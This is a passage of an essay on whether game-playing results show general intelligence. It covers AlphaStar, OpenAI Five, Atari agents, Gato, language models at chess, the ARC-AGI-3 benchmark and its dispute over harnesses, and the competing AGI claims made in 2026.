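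The essay's author later retracted the claim that DeepMind had given up on beating the very best players, but stood by the rest of the essay. The author had based that claim on a statement by DeepMind's David Silver that the lab "may rest at this point". Soon afterwards, at the BlizzCon gaming convention in November 2019, a newer AlphaStar played Serral, the 2018 world champion. By the author's account, it won four games to one, though two of the wins were very close, and it played three of the five games with Protoss, its best race. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, even as Serral's later army repeatedly destroyed them.

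There is also some doubt about how good AlphaStar's new strategies were. In the early matches it built more workers than professionals usually do, apparently to protect its economy against raids, and many players wondered whether they should copy it. At the end of 2020 a reader of the essay reported that no professional seemed to have built extra workers for that reason in about 1,000 games of a leading tournament played since those matches. The extra workers may have suited AlphaStar's own style of play without being a better strategy for everyone.

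AlphaStar showed that a program could play StarCraft at a very high level without looking ahead through possible moves, though many people had expected the game to require explicit planning. Chollet therefore went too far when he argued, before the first matches, that nobody would learn anything from a program's success or failure at such games because enough training data can produce skill at any fixed task. But the result was also a discovery about StarCraft, which, like chess after Deep Blue, became a weaker test of the ability it had seemed to require.

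### What would a fair match prove?

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest between a person and a machine can be unfair. They wrote before AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, but the table applies their questions to that version.

| Dimension | Question | AlphaStar and its human opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both receive the same information? | Both used a camera, but AlphaStar received lists of units and their properties instead of an image |
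| Output | Can both act in the same ways and at the same speed? | AlphaStar had a speed limit but didn't have to handle a mouse |
| Experience | Have both practised equally? | AlphaStar practised far more than any person could |
| Knowledge | Can both draw on what others have learned? | AlphaStar trained on 971,000 games; people can study recordings too, but not that many |
| Compute | Do both have similar computing power? | AlphaStar played on one consumer graphics chip but needed hundreds of specialised chips in training; there is no agreed comparison with a brain |
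| Psychological | Can both get tired or nervous? | Only the people could |
| Common sense | Do both know relevant things about the world? | People knew, for example, that a wall with a gap in it won't keep anyone out |

People also differ in some of these ways. We usually count a human player's greater knowledge or calm as skill, though we may call the same advantage unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood person, and that success at any single game can't show human-level intelligence, although it can still be a real achievement.

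The second conclusion doesn't depend on the first, because even a perfectly fair game of StarCraft would test only StarCraft. Differences in speed and precision are a serious problem if we want to know who has the better strategy, but the amount of practice matters much more if we want to know how efficiently a system learns. Each agent in the early version of AlphaStar played for up to 200 years of game time. Someone who played eight hours a day for ten years would have a little over three years of game time. A program that reached Grandmaster level after three years of play would be much better evidence of general learning ability, even if it clicked faster than any person.

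Madan argues that practice should count for less, because evolution has prepared human brains in ways that are hard to compare with a program's training. He thinks researchers should look instead at the quality of a player's decisions during the match. That makes sense for studying strategy but is less helpful for judging generality, because a program could make excellent decisions in StarCraft and still need another 200 years of practice to learn the next game.

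Volz and Naujoks (2020) argue in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* that it is hard to tell which parts of programs like AlphaStar would work elsewhere, because these programs combine many methods and cost so much to train that there is usually only one successful example. Smaller experiments that removed one part of AlphaStar at a time help with this, but all of them were run on StarCraft.

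### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one *hero*, a character with special abilities. OpenAI at first simplified several rules, then dropped most of these changes but still allowed only a limited set of heroes. Its agents could also read the exact health of every visible unit, while a person has to click on a unit to see this.

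The program beat a team of strong semi-professionals in 2018, then lost to professionals at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* attributed the losses to too little training, some bugs and the remaining hand-written logic. In April 2019 a new version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. By then the program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, according to an OpenAI executive in The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019).

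The agents showed some signs of generality within the game. OpenAI had trained them only with copies of themselves as teammates, but they could also play alongside people without extra training, and this worked better than OpenAI had expected.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for a few days, partly to find out whether anyone could exploit it. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that it won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, according to Jeffrey in *OpenAI's Dota 2 agents display their dominance over mere mortals*. The public games, including those in which people and agents were teammates, totaled 10.7 years of play. According to GamesBeat, the program generated about as much experience in 12 minutes of training.

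One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* attributes this to consistent *split-pushing*, in which players attack different parts of the map instead of fighting as a group. If OpenAI Five had lost 0.6% of its games at random, the chance of losing any particular ten in a row would have been less than one in 10^22. The team had almost certainly found a weakness that was not apparent from the overall win rate, much as attackers later did with KataGo.

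AlphaStar's Grandmaster rating could hide weaknesses in the same way. It played under anonymous accounts so that people wouldn't recognise it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't directly measure whether an opponent could exploit it over repeated games. *Take That, Humans!* describes visitors queuing to play it at BlizzCon, where one streamer reportedly lost only three of ten games and seemed to have worked out how to beat it by the end.

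## Do many games, or games never seen before, make better evidence?

A program can reach StarCraft's top league and still be unable to play anything else, so success at one game is weak evidence of generality. Researchers have tried to get better evidence by testing programs on many games, or on games that neither the programs nor their makers have seen.

### A score over a whole class of games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, began with Legg and Hutter's score over every computable environment and tried to turn it into something a researcher could calculate. They kept only games, which for their purposes had to end after a finite number of moves and return a score within fixed limits. The games would come from a *game description language*, a notation for writing down rules. Each game's complexity would be

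K(μ) = l(μ) + log τ(μ),

where l is the length of the game's description in that language and τ is the time a computer needs to run the game once. A researcher can measure or estimate both, whereas nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Each game still has a weight of 2^(−K). With a logarithm to base 2, that works out as 2^(−l) ÷ τ, so one more bit of description halves a game's weight, and so does doubling its running time.

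Nobody could play every game in the language, so the researcher would pick games at random, in proportion to their weights, and average the program's scores. With 100 games scored from 0 to 1, the standard error would be at most 0.05, and more games would reduce it.

Schaul and his co-authors also considered how to score learning. Averaging every attempt would penalise exploration, and rewarding improvement would encourage a program to play badly at first. They proposed instead a practice phase followed by a scored one. The program would not choose what to learn, but it would decide, within a time limit, when it had learned enough and then switch irreversibly to the scored phase.

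One objection is that most randomly generated games would be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues reply that all reasonable programs would get the same results on those games, so the interesting ones would determine the ranking. That is true, but if only two games in a sample of 100 are interesting, the ranking depends on just those two.

The weights also depend on the choice of language, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. The rules of noughts and crosses take up two pages in one such language, from Stanford University, and six lines in another, Ludi, which was designed for board games.

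Stanford designed its language for a contest in *general game playing*, which began in 2005. A program receives the rules of a game at the start of a match, has a short time to process them, and then plays. Its makers can't build in an opening book or a formula for scoring positions, because they don't know what the game will be. CadiaPlayer, which won the contest several times, used Monte Carlo tree search, the sampling method that had strengthened Go programs.

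This excludes much of the engineering that went into Deep Blue. But the program can use the rules as a perfect simulator, and Schaul and colleagues note that a complete description of the game favours reasoning over learning. They add that few teams took part. The contest tests whether a program can use rules it has been given, as people do with a new board game, but not whether it can discover them.

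### One method or one player?

Programs had to discover more for themselves in Atari games. In 2013, Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Two years later, DeepMind described a program called DQN that learned 49 of these games from the screen image and the score. It reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, but trained a new network for each one on about 38 days of play.

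Later programs had much higher average scores but still failed at a few games, usually because rewards were rare or came long after the actions that earned them. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. It learns a family of policies, each of which tries to maximise

game score + β × novelty.

A policy with a large β explores, while one with β at zero only tries to score points. The policies also differ in how heavily they discount later rewards. Another part of the program tracks which policies have been scoring well and uses them more often. Agent57 therefore chooses how to learn, though not what to learn, and can explore a lot in one game and hardly at all in another.

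Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games, which is more than 40 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A later DeepMind program, MEME, reduced the number of frames about 200-fold. Both programs started from scratch on each game, so nothing they learned on one game helped them with another.

Gato, the DeepMind model that Loukides criticised for being unable to choose what to learn, used one set of weights for all its tasks. It converts images, text, button presses and robot movements into a single sequence and predicts what comes next. DeepMind trained it mostly on recordings of specialist programs that had each mastered one task. Gato reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, and it matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games.

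Gato combined many skills in one network, but other programs had learned most of the game skills first. DeepMind also tested whether Gato's training helped it learn four tasks it hadn't been trained on. The training helped with some, but not with an Atari boxing game.

Student of Games, which DeepMind published in 2023, combines methods from research on chess and Go with methods from research on poker. AlphaZero's search doesn't work in poker, because a good bet depends on what the opponent thinks you might be holding. Student of Games therefore tracks how likely each player is to hold each possible hand, given the play so far. It searches a growing tree of possible actions and repeatedly shifts its strategy towards the actions that would have done better, while a neural network estimates the value of positions at the edge of the tree. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and *Scotland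 Yard*, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose location is usually hidden. It beat a leading poker program but was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

In 2011, Schaul and colleagues wrote that an agent able to play both Go and poker at a high level would arguably be more generally intelligent than anything that existed at the time. Student of Games nearly meets that description, but it is one algorithm that produces a different player for each game.

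| System | One set of weights for every game? | Did learning one game help with another? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | No, each network started afresh |
| Agent57 | No | No, each network started afresh |
| Gato | Yes | Earlier training helped with some new tasks, but not with Atari boxing |
| Student of Games | No | No, each game had its own training |

Success across many games is good evidence that a *method* is general, but not that the players it produces are. Agent57, for example, used one method to train a separate player for each of 57 Atari games. Its results are better evidence of a general method than AlphaZero's results on three board games, because the Atari games differ more from one another.

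### Language models at the chessboard

Large language models have the opposite strengths. With one set of weights, a model can discuss law, write software and attempt almost any game described in words, though it often doesn't play very well.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, opened the Game Arena with a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. The models received positions as text and couldn't consult a chess program. They had a few chances to correct an illegal move before losing the game. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost its match against OpenAI's o3 because it kept making illegal moves. o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200 and Grok's at about 800, which is a beginner's rating.

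In February 2026, the Arena added poker and Werewolf, a party game of bluffing and persuasion. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led its chess rankings. These rankings compare language models only with each other, so they don't show how well a model would play against a strong human.

Transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, can play chess well, so the network type doesn't explain the weak play in 2025. In 2024 a team at DeepMind trained one on 10 million chess games, with a chess program's evaluations of the positions. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess without searching ahead, but it could only play chess.

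A narrow program can therefore be superhuman at chess while a broad model is mediocre. A poor chess result is about as weak as evidence against general intelligence as a good one is for it, since most people of normal intelligence would also struggle to reach 1,200. The models' illegal moves are more informative, because a person who had read as much about chess would surely know how the pieces move. By Chollet's standard, which compares skill with the experience behind it, a model that has read thousands of games and still makes illegal moves has learned chess inefficiently.

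### Pokémon and other long games

A chess game lasts perhaps 40 moves for each side. A role-playing game such as *Pokémon* takes thousands of actions, and the player has to remember where they have been and what they were trying to do. Anthropic began streaming its Claude model playing *Pokémon Red* in February 2025. Progress was slow, and according to a post cited in AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk, the model was stuck in a single town for three days.

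In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* after about 800 hours. The independent engineer who ran it had built a harness that mapped explored areas and could call helper agents for tasks such as boulder puzzles. Newer models seem to need less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone.

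In the talk that AI Engineer summarises, Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems, pointed out that models had already seen Pokémon material in training. When a model heads for the right cave, an observer therefore can't tell whether it worked out where to go or remembered a walkthrough.

Newer games avoid part of this problem. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol completing a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised that challenge, but the game is a sequel, and players had been discussing the original online for years.

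### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses games invented for the test. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition follows the measure of intelligence developed by François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player acts through some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicks on a cell. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no numbers, letters, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win.

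In an invented example, a player might press a key and see a blue square move. Pushing the square against a red bar turns the bar, which opens a gap in a wall. The player may guess that the square has to go through the gap, try it, and reach a new level. That level might have two bars that turn in opposite directions. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize set up a small game studio to make these games and checked them for shortcuts in two ways. The developers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the easy opening levels.

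There are 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 *semi-private* games to test companies' models and reserves another 55 for its annual competition. The two hidden sets are deliberately harder than the public one, and most of their games work differently from the public games.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the developers kept it only if at least two of the ten completed every level. This shows that each game is humanly possible, but not that a typical person could complete them all. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set.

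### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a is the number of actions the AI system needs to complete a level and h is the human baseline, the level score is

(h ÷ a)².

The baseline is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level, so people who gave up don't lower the standard. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level. One that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops systems at five times the baseline to save money. It also caps the credit for beating the baseline, so that a lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere.

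Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 through 5, in order, for a total of 15. A system that matched the baseline on the first four levels but never finished the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 67%. A system that finished all five but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%.

The percentage is therefore not the share of games a system can complete. A system could score 62.7%, for example, by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest. ARC Prize's observations suggest that the second description is usually closer. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model had worked out how a game functioned, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to use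 many more actions than people to solve levels.

The test counts only a model's moves as actions, even if the model evaluates thousands of plans first. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much experience the model needs. But Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge, and the test doesn't measure how much of that a model has from training. The designers try to keep that advantage small by making the games unfamiliar.

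### From 0.5% to 99.9%

These are the main official results on the semi-private games. The first is from the April 2026 version of the paper.

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
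| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 made almost no progress, scoring 0.50%. A system that matched the human baseline on the first level of every five-level game but completed no further levels would have scored 6.7%.

According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 completed four of them at or above human level and translated some tasks into algebra, including equations for reflections. Astra kept similar notes in a shorthand it made up as it played, recording where objects were and which controls changed them.

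Astra's last two rows come from the same model playing the same games. The standard harness gives every model a short prompt and the same simple interface. It keeps a record of earlier moves and any notes the model includes in its replies, but discards the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deletes the oldest messages when the record exceeds 175,000 characters. One screen contains 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 40 screens.

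The Provider Adapter lets a company use its own ordinary memory features. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between actions and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. A person playing under the standard conditions would have a notebook and a partial recording of the game, but would forget their thoughts each time they pressed a key.

Memory made a large difference. With its reasoning setting off, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. On the standard harness, it also scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than on the "low" setting (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

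### The harness dispute

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. In July it reported that retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model generated to a sixth. The company argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, and that it used these settings in its own products.

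Chollet largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes general features that any customer can use, which he considers fair, from harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but considers this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

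ARC Prize had a good reason to exclude specially made harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. In the paper's example, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness seems to have supplied strategies that suited only some games, so part of the intelligence behind the high score came from the people who built it.

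Public scores are even less informative. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho with a self-reported 100% on the public games in July 2026. ARC Prize released a program that also scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claim that Opus 5 scores 99.95% in their harness, compared with its official 30.16%, but they have an interest in showing that harnesses matter.

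After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with Sol's 7.8%.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction, though. With the same two memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones where Astra reached 99.9%. The harness explains the difference between Astra's two scores, but not Astra's large lead over Sol under either set of conditions.

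The standard score is best for comparing models from different companies, since they all use the same interface. The adapter score seems better for comparing a model with people, who remember their recent thoughts. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. That is a reasonable goal, but we wouldn't usually call a person unintelligent if they failed a test because someone kept erasing their memory.

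Results from *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games about discovering rules, point to a different explanation for the early failures than OpenAI's. Its researchers imitated five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, completed every level of all five. This suggests that the model's difficulty was partly with seeing and spatial reasoning.

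But the text versions weren't exact copies, and they came from the easier public set. Short strings also take much less memory than large grids, so the experiment can't separate trouble seeing the grids from trouble remembering them. ARC Prize argues that perception wasn't the limit, because Opus 4.6 could solve some of the original grid games with the right harness. All three explanations may be partly right. The score of 0.40% showed that the model couldn't learn these games through that interface, but it didn't show which ability the model lacked.

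### What unseen games rule out

Several objections to the older milestones don't apply to ARC-AGI-3. Unlike AlphaZero, Astra had to discover the rules and got no practice on these games before the test. It also used a single set of weights for all the games, even though each had different rules.

Astra also learned quickly by human standards. At maximum effort on the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is the kind of result Chollet's definition requires, and it is much stronger evidence of general learning ability than a victory at StarCraft.

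Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. People therefore still cost far less per game, though they were not more efficient in the number of actions they used.

Developers can also prepare a model for games nobody has seen by having a model generate thousands of similar games, solve them, and then train on the successful solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one case, a Google model correctly used those puzzles' code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. ARC Prize therefore made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games less like the public ones. But outsiders can't inspect a company's training data, so they can't easily tell how unfamiliar the games were to Astra.

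People also still invent the games, decide what counts as winning and choose to score actions instead of time or money. The test therefore comes much closer to measuring whether a system can learn any task it is given than whether it can choose what to learn.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but still says, as it did at the launch, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. It notes that the games have a narrow format, their rules involve no chance, and each has a fixed goal. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves.

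Some researchers want harder unseen games first. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) records people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3, to study how they form and revise their ideas. It notes that well-designed harnesses now saturate the public games, and recommends new games that contradict familiar assumptions, require players to gather evidence over time, and test whether they can recover from mistakes. For instance, a game in which objects fall upwards would penalise players who rely too much on ordinary physics.

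### Rules that change without warning

Once a player has worked out an ARC-AGI-3 game, its basic rules stay the same, even though later levels add to them. Samothrakis and colleagues wanted games without that security. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty:

- *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing the game well enough, so practice reduces it.
- *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance, such as a roll of the dice. Practice can't remove it, but a player can learn the odds.
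- *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty about events for which there is no basis for calculating odds at all.

Most research on games deals with the first two. In a *game of Knightian uncertainty*, the rules, the rewards, the available actions and what the player can see may all change at any point, and the player doesn't know what changes are possible. For example, the rook might begin to move like a bishop halfway through a chess game. More drastically, a player who had learned only backgammon might suddenly have to play draughts with the remaining pieces.

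Someone who knows chess would be annoyed by the new rook but could keep playing. AlphaZero's network would still value the rook as though it moved in straight lines, and its search would also go wrong unless someone updated the rules in its simulator. Samothrakis and colleagues believe that the real world is full of changes like this and that these changes are to blame for slow progress in robotics and self-driving cars.

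One proposed test has two stages. In the first, a program learns one game, such as standard chess, and then plays variants with different starting positions, boards or pieces. In the second, it has to play an unrelated game, such as poker or backgammon. It gets perhaps five to ten demonstration games and no simulator, so it can't search ahead using the rules.

This would be a demanding test of transfer, but it doesn't quite match their definition. In the test, the game changes between stages and the program then sees demonstrations, while the definition allows the game to change in the middle of play with no demonstration. The test would also need a human baseline, because someone who knew only chess and watched ten hands of poker without being told the rules might not play well either.

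Astra's results are relevant because it coped with new rules without a simulator or demonstrations. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether a model notices when something it has learned stops being true. ARC Prize could test this by reversing a familiar rule without warning in the fourth level of a game and counting how many actions people and models waste before they adjust.

Even then, the change would be unexpected only the first time. If every game had a reversal in its fourth level, developers would soon train their models to look for one, and players would know the odds. To keep the uncertainty Knightian, designers would have to keep inventing changes that nobody had prepared for. They would also need to check that people could cope with each change, since no player could adapt to rules that changed at random after every move.

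## Why do people disagree about whether AGI already exists?

Within four days of GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the head of the chip company Nvidia had both said that AGI was here, though ARC Prize didn't treat the model's scores as proof of it. Some critics questioned OpenAI's published test results, but most of the argument was about what any such results would have to show to establish AGI.

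### The claims of 2026

"For me personally, I do think we're there," Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Earlier in the year he had told an interviewer he was "70 to 80% there", R&D World reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes him leaving readers to decide for themselves, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim in its launch materials. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, though OpenAI had once expected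 a single moment that everyone would recognise.

Press reports gave different versions of OpenAI's definition of AGI. Business Standard used the one in the company's charter, under which AGI outperforms people at *most* economically valuable work. Fortune (2026) said AGI does *all* such work at least as well as people. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. A system that beat people at 60% of valuable work and failed at the rest would meet the first definition but not the second, and it's unclear whether it would meet the third.

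Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The Next Web (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang may still be right, but someone who profits from the claim might well make it whether or not it is true, so his statement is weak evidence.

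It was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," as Geo News (2026) reports. He had in mind something like an app that goes viral, is briefly worth a billion dollars and then, in his words, "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

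The March claim at least came with a test. Gil Luria, a stock analyst, told Fortune (2026) that Astra could pass it in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent alone, builds such a business. One success might not mean much, because viral hits depend heavily on luck. If a million agents each launched an app with a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one hit would be about 63%, even if none had any talent for business.

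By November some other technology executives were using the term "superintelligence", which usually means AI that far exceeds people across a broad range of intellectual work. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* describes how Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on their companies' earnings calls, about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to do the same. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI".

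On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and gave no evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). If mathematicians confirm the proof, it would be an astonishing result, but in only one subject and obtained together with an expert.

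Ethan Mollick was more careful in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, also from November. He defined AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. By that standard, he judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Unlike a three-word post, this lets critics say whether they reject his definition or his assessment of the model.

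### The AGI Society's comparison

Brockman and Huang hadn't proposed a test for Astra, so the AGI Society, which organises the field's research conference, compared Astra's published results against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Its comparison, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026), found no generally accepted test of AGI.

The proposed tests for AGI vary widely. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. In the coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A chatbot might pass the imitation game without being able to attempt the coffee test, and people who think a mind doesn't need a body wouldn't count that against it.

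The society had no results from Astra itself for several tests. It marked its entries for the imitation game and the Lovelace test "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the evidence came from earlier OpenAI models. That evidence is a reasonable guide because new models are usually better than old ones, but they aren't always better at everything. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents.

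The society found a more serious case in mathematics. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for moving fluids. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then translated it into a formal language and checked it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra gets credit only for that later work, and outside mathematicians still had to examine the result.

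Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes the society's conclusion as cautious, saying that the published evidence doesn't yet justify calling Astra AGI. It adds that a missing test isn't the same as a failed one.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The society's list includes a test that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight or more of its ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

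Four of the tasks, on films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs, come from Marcus's earlier list of five. Three more require ordinary professional or everyday competence: writing short biographies without inventing facts, writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The last three are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery, all with little or no human help.

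The test is harder than it looks because a system must pass eight tasks, and only seven are below the level of a major prize. It would therefore have to do at least one thing at that level, and hardly any living person could pass eight. Passing would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, but failing would be only weak evidence that a system was less generally intelligent than an ordinary adult.

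Astra's record on the individual tasks is mixed. Its ARC-AGI-3 results count in its favour on new games, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task about proofs, but Marcus and Brundage wanted a system that could handle arbitrary proofs, not just one. Invented facts are a bigger worry. According to Live Science, OpenAI's internal tests gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 51% on a different test. Both figures could be right because the tests differed, but neither measures how often Astra would invent a legal case.

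Forrester, a research firm, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped develop the ten-domain definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, then turned to a bet that includes tasks closer to superintelligence. The bet does include such tasks, but the claim that he switched to it is weaker. The bet dates from 2024 and the definition from 2025. Nobody had shown that Astra met the easier ten-domain standard either, so Marcus can't be abandoning a test that a machine was known to have passed.

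### One system, five verdicts

The table applies four main definitions to Astra, along with Huang's test from March.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Economic: outperforms people at most valuable work | Untested | 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on multi-step business workflows, but no comparison with workers across most jobs |
| Cognitive profile: matches a well-educated adult in ten domains | Untested | In August 2026 the project's website listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
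| Efficient learning: acquires any skill a person can, as efficiently | Met in one kind of game, untested elsewhere | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, using OpenAI's memory features |
| Self-directed learning: decides what to learn | Untested | The games' designers chose the goals, and OpenAI's staff choose its research questions |
| Huang's March test: builds a billion-dollar company, however briefly | Not met | No known example |

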